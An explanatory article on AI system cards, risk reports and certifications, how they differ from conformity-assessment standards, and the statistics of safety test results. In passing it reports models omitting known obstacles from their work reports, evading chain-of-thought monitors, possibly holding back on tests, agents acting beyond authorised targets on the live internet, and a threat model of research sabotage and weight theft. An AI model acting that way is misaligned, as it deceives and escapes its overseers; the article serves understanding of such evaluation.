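# Safety documents published by AI developers, and how they differ from certifications and industry standards

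## Who makes a safety statement, about what, and who checks it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents about the safety of their own products. The best known is the system card, in which a developer reports the tests, safeguards and risk judgements for the released version of a model. Developers also publish risk reports, accounts of incidents, safety policies and advertising. Makers of older kinds of products, from lifts to medical devices, use industry standards, declarations of conformity, certificates and audit reports. Some AI developers now hold certificates too, so both sets of documents can appear on one company's website, often using the same words ("assessment", "independent", "compliance") with quite different meanings.

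Most of the AI safety documents come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their day. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on such companies, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### One release and four statements

On 22 September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then writes text and computer code on request. A customer who wanted to know whether Claude Opus 5.5 was safe could find at least four statements that seemed relevant.

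Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is written for buyers. It gives the price (40% less to run than the previous Opus 5) and reports the best scores of any model to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published the same day, includes both good and less flattering results. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, working through a task by itself with software tools, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in the comparison.

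Anthropic refers readers of the card to a third document, its company-wide risk report of August 2026, for the danger that the model might act against its makers' intentions. The report is 186 pages long and the second of its kind, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The period it covers ended on 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out. The fourth statement dates from January 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

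Safety statements differ in who issues them, what they describe (a model, a deployed system, an organisation or an event), and what criteria the issuer applies. They also differ in who checks them and what follows if they are wrong.

| | Launch post | System card | Risk report | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Schellman Compliance, a certification body |
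| Object | The product on sale | Opus 5.5, in several test configurations | Anthropic's models and its precautions over some months | Anthropic's management system for AI |
| Yardstick | Comparison with older and rival models | Anthropic's own safety policy; comparison with its other models | Anthropic's own scale of risk ("very low", "low") | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Checker | Nobody outside, as a rule | Anthropic's staff; outside testers on chosen topics | Reviewers of Anthropic's choosing | Schellman, which itself answers to an accreditation board |
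| If wrong | Correction; law on misleading advertising | Correction; penalties where a disclosure law applies | A changed rating in a later report | The certifier can suspend or withdraw it |

An incident report covers an event, such as a break-in or a failed safeguard. The table has no column for incident reports because nobody issues them as a routine part of a release.

### The model and the product around it

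The object is the hardest of the five to identify, because one name often refers to several things. A model, strictly speaking, is the enormous set of numbers that training produces, which turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with everything the developer adds to it, including standing instructions, software tools, filters and rules about who may use what. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely. Developers build some safeguards into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards belong to the system, such as a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks content in prohibited categories.

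Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, describes a single model offered in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A statement about what the model can do therefore applies to both forms, but a statement about what a member of the public can get from it may apply to only one.

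The name "Opus 5.5" can also cover more than one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Such substitutions also affect the advertised performance figures. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that the company ran its benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with the production safeguards switched on. Whenever a safeguard intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the cybersecurity tasks, and Opus 5 finished those in biology and in the development of advanced language models. Anthropic adds that this probably lowered the scores. The software company Zapier ran one of the benchmarks itself, without any fallback model, and counted each intervention as a failure. Anthropic's scores for "Opus 5.5" therefore describe a system of several models, while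 Zapier's describes Opus 5.5 without its usual substitutes.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions, and its result depends on those conditions. Anthropic (2026) keeps a Transparency Hub with plain-language summaries of its cards. The entry for the small model Haiku 5.5 describes a test with 61 requests for help with forbidden work, such as writing malware, each run ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. Anthropic explains that, unless noted otherwise, tests in this group measure the model without the extra safeguards in its products. The 81.0% therefore measures how often Opus 5.5 itself refuses, and doesn't imply that a criminal who asks it for malware would succeed about one time in five. The product's filters might stop many of the remaining attempts or few of them, and finding out would require a test of the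 whole system.

Developers sometimes test a version of a model that they do not sell. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This is a sensible way to measure ability, since testers learn little about a model's ability when it refuses, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

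Testing a model does not show how the organisation behind it operates. The August risk report gives an example. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers were missing from the contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester with access only to the model could have tested it for a year without discovering this, because the fault lay in how the company applied its safeguards. The case also shows one way a developer can respond when a safety statement turns out to be wrong. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and, as ai.rud.is notes, retroactively worsened its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Readers of the earlier rating had no way to know that it was based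 on a mistake.

### First, second and third parties

Other industries have long had standard terms for who checks what. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define them in ISO/IEC 17000, whose current edition dates from 2020. The standard covers conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a page from the British standards body, lists testing, inspection, validation, verification, certification and accreditation among conformity assessment activities. The 2020 edition added a defined term for the thing being assessed, the "object of conformity assessment", and separate entries for impartiality and independence.

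The standard classifies assessors by their relation to that object. A first party supplies the object or is the object, as when a company assesses itself. A second party, typically a buyer, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the object.

An attestation is the statement that concludes an assessment. Under the ISO/IEC definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces in the glossary of a European data-infrastructure project, someone must first decide that the object meets the requirements set for it and then issue a statement saying so. An attestation by the first party is called a declaration, and one by a third party is called a certification. The one exception is a third-party attestation that a testing or certification body is competent to do that work, which is called accreditation. An attestation by a buyer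 has no special term. ISO/IEC notes that the assurance an attestation gives is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. This applies to both certificates and makers' own declarations.

In Anthropic's certificate, Schellman, a third party, attests that the company's management system meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited Schellman to do such work.

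A developer's own documents are harder to classify, but internal review of them is first-party, however tough it is. Anthropic, for example, removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave them to an internal "Stress-Testing Team". Such a team may find serious errors and can see evidence that the public cannot, but its members work for the company whose claims they examine.

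A third party can test an AI model without certifying it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Opus 5.5 before its release. "Third party" seems a fair description because METR sells no competing product and did the work unpaid, although Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) issued no attestation. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

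### The papers that come with a kettle

An electric kettle illustrates these distinctions. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers boil one dry, spill water over the base, measure how much current leaks to the casing, and record the figures in a test report. The report is useful mainly to readers who know how much leakage is too much.

The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, a page stating that this type of kettle meets certain named requirements. European Union law lets the maker of an ordinary kettle sign this declaration and put the CE mark on the product without having an outside body check the kettle first. Many shoppers mistake the CE mark for an official seal of approval.

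The German GS mark, a certifier's mark, may appear on a kettle only after an authorised outside body has examined that type of product, and the body can withdraw the mark if later kettles fall short. An accreditation body examines the test houses and certifiers, not the kettles themselves. A hotel chain that buys a thousand kettles and tests a few in its own workshop is acting as a second party.

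The factory may also hold a certificate for its quality management, most often under ISO 9001. For this, an outside auditor checks how the firm plans its work, keeps records and corrects mistakes. This is third-party certification, but it doesn't include any measurements of the kettles. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is of this kind.

A system card is most like a test report with the maker's conclusions attached, and those conclusions come close to a declaration. For example, Anthropic writes that it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and it chooses safeguards to match. A kettle maker tests against limits that a standards committee agreed and that rival kettles must also meet. The thresholds for Opus 5.5, however, come from Anthropic's own safety policy, so one company wrote the requirements, ran most of the tests and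 decided whether the model met them. Anthropic may have done all of this carefully, but a reader who wants to know whether the thresholds are in the right place will need another source.

### Card as approval, certificate as test result

News coverage can make outside testing look like approval. The Italian news site Key4biz covered the Opus 5.5 release under the headline *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni* ("Anthropic releases the first model approved by outside parties"). A few lines down, its writer concedes that the outside tests are technically neither a certification nor an independent authorisation to release. Someone who read only the headline would have wrongly believed that outside parties had approved the model.

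A hurried buyer could read Anthropic's launch post and think METR had confirmed the company's alignment audit, because the post names METR and a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, in one sentence and reports the model's record result on the audit in the next. Both sentences are accurate, but METR says expressly that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

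For the certificate, the auditor assessed how Anthropic works as a company, not Opus 5.5, which appeared about twenty months after Anthropic announced the certificate. The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of the certified framework. A hospital's purchasing officer might reasonably but mistakenly conclude from this that someone had tested the model on offer and found that it behaved as intended.

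Discarding the card because the developer wrote it would be an equally bad error. In it, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A buyer with those uses in mind needs that finding, and a management-system certificate would not include it.

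## What a system card is and what it contains

The system card developed from a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish one or two pages on how well it works, for whom and under what conditions. The paper cited the electronics industry, where manufacturers issue datasheets showing how a component performs in different tests. Machine learning had no equivalent, and people often discovered a model's faults only once it was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

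### The nine headings of a model card

The proposed card opens with model details (developer, date, version and type) and intended use, which includes uses the developer advises against. The factors section lists things that could change the model's performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The metrics section explains which error rates the developer measured and why. Two sections describe the evaluation data and the training data, and the quantitative analyses section gives the results. The card closes with ethical considerations, then caveats and recommendations.

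Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to split results by group, and also by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. They cite a 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected it because the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women in its secretarial jobs were white and the Black workers in its factories were men, so looking at sex and race separately missed Black women.

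"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one of which is for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists the program's intended uses, which include light ones, such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, and describing images to blind people. It lists detecting emotions as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the pictures judged only physical appearance.

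The card gives four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong. Overall, all four are between 4% and 14%, but the card also breaks them down by age and sex, and the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups.

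"Model Cards for Model Reporting" concludes from these figures that the program suits tasks such as picking out "fun moments" from an album, where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence. It suggests that further training on pictures of older men might help. It also lists as a caveat that the data had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier research had found serious errors related to them.

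Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing. They meant a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks. Developers now usually report part of that review in the system card itself.

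### From the model to the system

Model cards are now routine on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Chae, Kim and colleagues trace this to the format's creators moving from Google to Hugging Face, which then adopted the format (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Each card is a text file with a block of machine-readable data at the top. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can run it.

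Companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it tend to publish system cards. They control the rest of the system as well as the model, so they can report on both. The "intended use" of a large language model is also hard to specify, because customers may ask the same model to draft a contract or repair a database. The smile detector had only one task, and a researcher could count its errors.

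Developers have not always used "model card" and "system card" consistently. In February 2026, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on one page of its Claude Opus 4.6 document, but in the same list of corrections it called the Opus 4.5 document a model card.

The contents have changed more than the name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has about one page on the model's data and training and 28 on monitorability, which means how reliably a supervisor, often another program, can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Twelve of those 28 pages cover a model's ability to evade the monitor. The nine sections before the risk assessment have no heading for results by demographic group, the main concern of the 2019 proposal. The closest is a section on users under 18.

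A developer can also extend a system card to cover new products after publishing it. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the Astra card on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI then covered an update to Sol and Luna in a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October.

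For some releases, developers publish a supplement to an older system card. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safeguards of GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Readers therefore need those cards to learn what the safeguards are, and must work out for themselves what differs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, is also labeled a supplement, but it has its own sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment.

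### Descriptions, measurements, judgements and promises

A system card contains four kinds of statements. A description explains how the developer built, trained or protected the model. A measurement reports a test result. A judgement applies a standard to evidence, such as a conclusion that a model has reached a certain level of danger. A promise states what the developer will do later. All four can be wrong, but their errors are discovered in different ways.

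OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains all of them. OpenAI published it on 17 November on its Deployment Safety Hub, a website for such documents. The card covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

| Part of the GPT-6.2 card | Main kind of statement | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training; use inside OpenAI | Description | Company records, which outsiders rarely see |
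| Test results | Measurement | Somebody repeats the test with the same access and settings |
| Decisions about danger thresholds | Judgement | New evidence, or a better reading of the old |
| Threat modelling | Judgement | Harm arises in a way that OpenAI had not considered |
| Safeguards | Description, with some promises | An audit, a failure in use, or OpenAI's later conduct |

OpenAI's descriptions of training data are usually very general. For GPT-5.2, the company listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, and described this mix as typical of its models. A publisher can't tell from this description whether OpenAI trained on a particular archive.

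The safety overview near the start of the GPT-6.2 card is more specific. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long commentaries on new cards, quotes its main points, several of which are unflattering measurements. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, had weakened, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

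OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as a model for customers' hardest projects. Customers who plan to give it such a project would benefit from reading the finding about obstacles first.

#### Danger levels and the tests behind them

In the preparedness assessment, OpenAI compares the models with the thresholds in its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI judged that both models reach its Critical level in cybersecurity and its High level in biology and chemistry. It judged that Astra, but not Sol, also reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, the capacity to help develop better AI. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

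OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a short summary published alongside the full card, defines the Critical level in cybersecurity. At this level, a model with suitable tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. People at the company or its parent foundation decide whether a model meets the definition. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), these decisions may go to the company's Safety Advisory Group for review and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for oversight.

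The card gives the tests behind each judgement. Five of them concern AI self-improvement:

- In one, the model receives the code and logs of a failed experiment at OpenAI and must find the cause.
- Another asks it to write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version does.
- A third measures whether it can cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch.
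- In a fourth, it must improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- The last ranks its work on machine-learning competition data against reference solutions.

OpenAI lists "additional informational assessments" separately from the evaluations it used to assess a level. This helps readers see which results it treated as evidence for its decision and which it added for background.

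Outside testers also contributed measurements, and the results conflict. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Zvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back. He may be wrong, but he could make this guess only because OpenAI published the conflicting results.

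#### Threats, safeguards and plans

The section on threats describes how an AI that does research could cause harm. The AI could corrupt the research by altering test results, planting flaws in software or giving colleagues misleading accounts of experiments. It could also obtain passwords or a copy of a model's weights and operate without authorisation. This list is a judgement about what might go wrong, and the monitoring and containment described next are OpenAI's response to it.

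These descriptions include some promises. OpenAI plans to offer a version of Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals, but only to a small, separately approved group. It has also begun to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, and is working out four scenarios for that purpose. Small changes of wording can matter a good deal in passages about the future. Zvi reports that on launch day OpenAI edited a statement about self-improvement, in effect from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen".

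#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's cards contain the same kinds of statements in a different order. The Opus 4.6 card starts with the model's capabilities, then covers its safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, conduct as an agent, and alignment, which roughly means whether the model acts as its developer intends.

The executive summary of the July 2026 system card for Opus 5 starts with evaluations under Anthropic's own frontier safety framework. Anthropic assesses Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated as very low. It considers Opus 5 no more capable overall and found no new worrying properties in it. This approach saves work when a more capable model is already on sale, but a mistake in the rating of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

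The Opus 5.5 system card contains both measurements, such as how often the model refuses requests when working as an agent, and judgements, such as Anthropic's conclusion about which biological weapons the model could help with.

### Corrections after publication

The other worked example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, is a card for a program that scores how toxic online comments are. It shows results for the program's first and fifth versions. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for the first would have misled a user of the fifth, so the paper calls for an updated card with each release.

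Developers sometimes revise a system card without changing the model. Nineteen days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. Anthropic lowered one of the benchmark scores in Opus 4.6's system card from 70.7% to 70.6%.

The Opus 4.6 card had also referred to a commitment about "all future models" that exceed the capabilities of Opus 4.5. Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match its original promise. The extra word means the commitment covers fewer models, and only readers who compared versions or checked the changelog would have noticed the change.

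OpenAI also has a Safety Evaluations Hub with results on topics including hallucinations (false statements that models make up) and resistance to jailbreaks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards describe safety metrics at launch, while the hub allows it to share them on an ongoing basis. A score quoted from a card is therefore more useful with the date of the version it came from.

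### How many models have a useful card

Few developers write as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found some kind of model card for all but two. They found safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%) and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for 106 (21.2%).

The study identified safety content largely by searching for keywords, which tends to overstate how informative the cards are. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" contains the keywords, but a user can't tell from it what anyone tested or which requests cause problems. The study found many such disclaimers. It also found that popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Meta's and Google's cards used more safety terms than most, and the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

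System cards also commonly leave out a model's links to earlier models. Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of an older one, and the new model may pick up the older one's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Few cards record this in any standard way, so a company that builds on such a model can't tell where the model's safety behaviour came from.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 Hugging Face cards of many types for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. Only about 20% dealt with interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. According to the paper, coverage of safety-related categories often falls below 50%, but interpretability is the only one for which its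 text gives a figure that low.

The study also counted 947 different section names in the 100 cards. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names, and even the licence, which is usually a single line, appeared under eight. Someone comparing a few dozen models would have to read each card in full, because searching for one heading would miss most of the relevant sections.

In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, including cards, technical reports and blog posts. The graders voted on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent, and safety topics counted for more. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. Deceptive behaviour was the weakest topic, on which the documentation lost 148 of 200 possible points.

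The grading cost less than $3, so others could repeat it often. But the scores measure how much a developer has written about a topic, not how good its tests are. xAI and Anthropic received similar scores, although the same paper describes Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 as the most fine-grained among the five frontier developers it reviewed.

### Late and missing cards

A system card may not cover every model in a family. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. A Pro customer who searched for "GPT-5.4 system card" would have found a document about a different model.

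Sometimes a developer publishes a system card on time but releases a document it relies on later. The Opus 4.6 card was already public by 6 February 2026, when Anthropic made its first corrections. Anthropic published the accompanying Sabotage Risk Report on 10 February and only then added links to it. A gap of a few days matters little to most customers but more to journalists and outside researchers, who do much of their reading in the first days after a release.

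### Whether a longer card is a better one

Zvi generally prefers long system cards. His *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and his *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic produces. A longer card has more room for inconvenient findings, such as GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out obstacles, which a two-page summary could easily omit.

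Zvi complains that Google's short card and Anthropic's long one both mention tests from which the companies say they learned a great deal, but withhold the results. The companies may have good reasons for this, for instance when the results would help someone build a weapon. But the reader learns only what the company did, even if the passage appears in a chapter of measurements.

Long cards can also lack the details that would let someone repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with basic settings, such as the form of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders had reported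 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database did not include, but a reader who wanted to repeat a developer's test would usually have had to ask the developer for them.

One proposed remedy is another kind of card, for test results, in which each score has a path showing exactly what was measured. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, shows that the score is for accuracy on the advanced part of a particular version called MATH-500. These paths don't make a card much longer, and they may be more useful to a specialist than another chapter of commentary.

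A developer could fill in every field and still have run a poor test. Its questions might be too easy, or have little to do with the danger the test is meant to measure. Complete reporting makes such weaknesses easier for others to find, if someone competent looks for them.

STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, covers what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, but sets no limit that a model must stay below. Reuel and colleagues compare it with fifteen other formats and tools, and class it as a partial framework for reporting that does not cover logs of individual test runs. The GPT-6.2 card shows why a reporting standard makes sense for biology. Sequitur Research found large improvements where OpenAI found little change, and a specialist trying to understand why would need to know what each of them asked the model, how hard they tried to get its best performance,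 and how they marked the answers.

### Cards for narrow tools

The short card format of 2019 still works well for a program with one task. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a child-safety image classifier, which sorts pictures as the smile detector does. The classifier's users can act directly on the error rates in the card.

Suppose a classifier of this kind wrongly flags 1% of harmless images and misses 10% of prohibited ones. If a website receives a million pictures a day, of which 100 are prohibited, the classifier would catch 90 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless pictures, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. From these figures, the website's owners would know that they can't close accounts automatically, and could estimate roughly how many people they need to check the flagged pictures. If they need too many, they can set the classifier to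 flag only the pictures it scores highest, though it will then miss more prohibited ones.

They could also test it on a sample of their own pictures to see whether the published rates hold for what their users upload. A law firm that buys GPT-6.2 Astra has a harder job. It knows from the card that the model leaves out obstacles more often than its predecessor did, but the rate in the firm's own work depends on the tasks its lawyers set, the documents they supply and how closely they check the results.

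## What a test result in a system card can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulation called The Last Ones, in which breaking into a company's network takes 32 steps. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. Those two runs are enough to show that GPT-5.5 can do it, but if all ten had failed, AISI could not have ruled out that the model would succeed in a later attempt.

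One sound observation is enough to establish that a model did something, but no finite number of tests can establish that it will not do it, because the next attempt may go differently.

A test result is unsound evidence of an ability if something else produced it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because the flaws were known, the solutions might have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers did not know about. It can't have memorised those, so they are much better evidence than the perfect score that it can find new flaws.

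System cards also contain many statements that something was not found, usually in careful wording. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A hurried reader may take the statement about jailbreaks to mean that none of that severity exists. Both statements report the outcome of a search, and how strong the evidence is depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools.

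### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test records what a model achieved with the prompts, tools and computing power that the testers gave it. Someone who uses better prompts, better tools or more computing power may get better results from the same model.

One such setting is how long the model reasons before it answers. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed Anthropic's card for Fable 5, reports that the model scored about 11.5% on a coding test called FrontierCode Diamond at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting. A tester who tried only low effort would have seen little more than a third of Fable 5's best score, and that result would not have shown that the model could score higher.

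OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, and says in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that this gives "an upper bound of capabilities". That bound applies only to the settings OpenAI tried, and a customer may exceed it by adding tools that OpenAI did not, writing better prompts, or trying again. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

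OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in its products, to capture the vast majority of use. That is reasonable, but the scores may not hold for a customer who chooses a higher setting.

Time limits also affect what a test can show. METR had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR calls its evaluation preliminary. A company that worked with the model for a year would probably find uses for it that nobody could find in two weeks.

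A score can also be too high because of contamination, marking errors or luck. AISI's result of two successes in ten attempts shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Absence claims call for a different calculation. Suppose that a model fails at some unknown rate p, and that testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A small p makes a clean record likely, and a large p makes it surprising. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

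(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model doesn't fail in any of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, testers would see no failures less than one time in twenty.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million tasks a day |
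|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The 3,000 failures a day in the second row are an upper bound, not a forecast. The true number may be zero, since a thousand trials without a failure are consistent with either figure. One failure in the thousand would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 0.47%.

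Whether a 0.3% failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A customer may not mind if a model formats three tables in a thousand badly. For a failure that could delete a hospital's records, a developer might want an upper bound of one in a million, which would require about three million trials without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one machine nearly six years. Developers can run thousands of trials at once, but many agent tasks take hours, and a person or program has to judge every result.

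A result of 0% should be reported with the number of runs. After its agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra never went outside the target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its protective mechanisms, did so in 48% of cases. If OpenAI ran the test 50 times, the upper bound on Astra's true rate is about 6%, and with 5,000 runs it would be 0.06%. Even 50 runs would be enough to show that Astra did better than Sol on this test, because luck could hardly explain such a large gap.

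### Independent trials, drawn from real use

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and testers drew them from the same kind of use the model will get after release. Tests of AI models rarely meet either condition fully.

Anthropic's test of forbidden requests on Haiku 5.5, for example, ran 61 requests ten times each. If a model refused all 610 times and the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 0.5%. But a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. In the extreme case, the other nine runs of each request add no information, so the test has only 61 independent trials and the bound is about 5%.

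Failures can also be concentrated in particular models. The UK AI Security Institute ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. The overall rate of 8% therefore describes neither model well. Because every run used the same challenge, the rate also can't be applied to other tasks without further evidence.

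When a model is in public use, one person can post a working jailbreak online and thousands of others can copy it. The average failure rate on last month's requests is then a poor guide to the next day's rate.

A test can overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use. Testers often choose difficult situations on purpose, so a model may fail more often in the test than in ordinary work. But they can only write scenarios for problems they have thought of or already seen in real incidents, so the test may miss others. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but says the testing still has limits.

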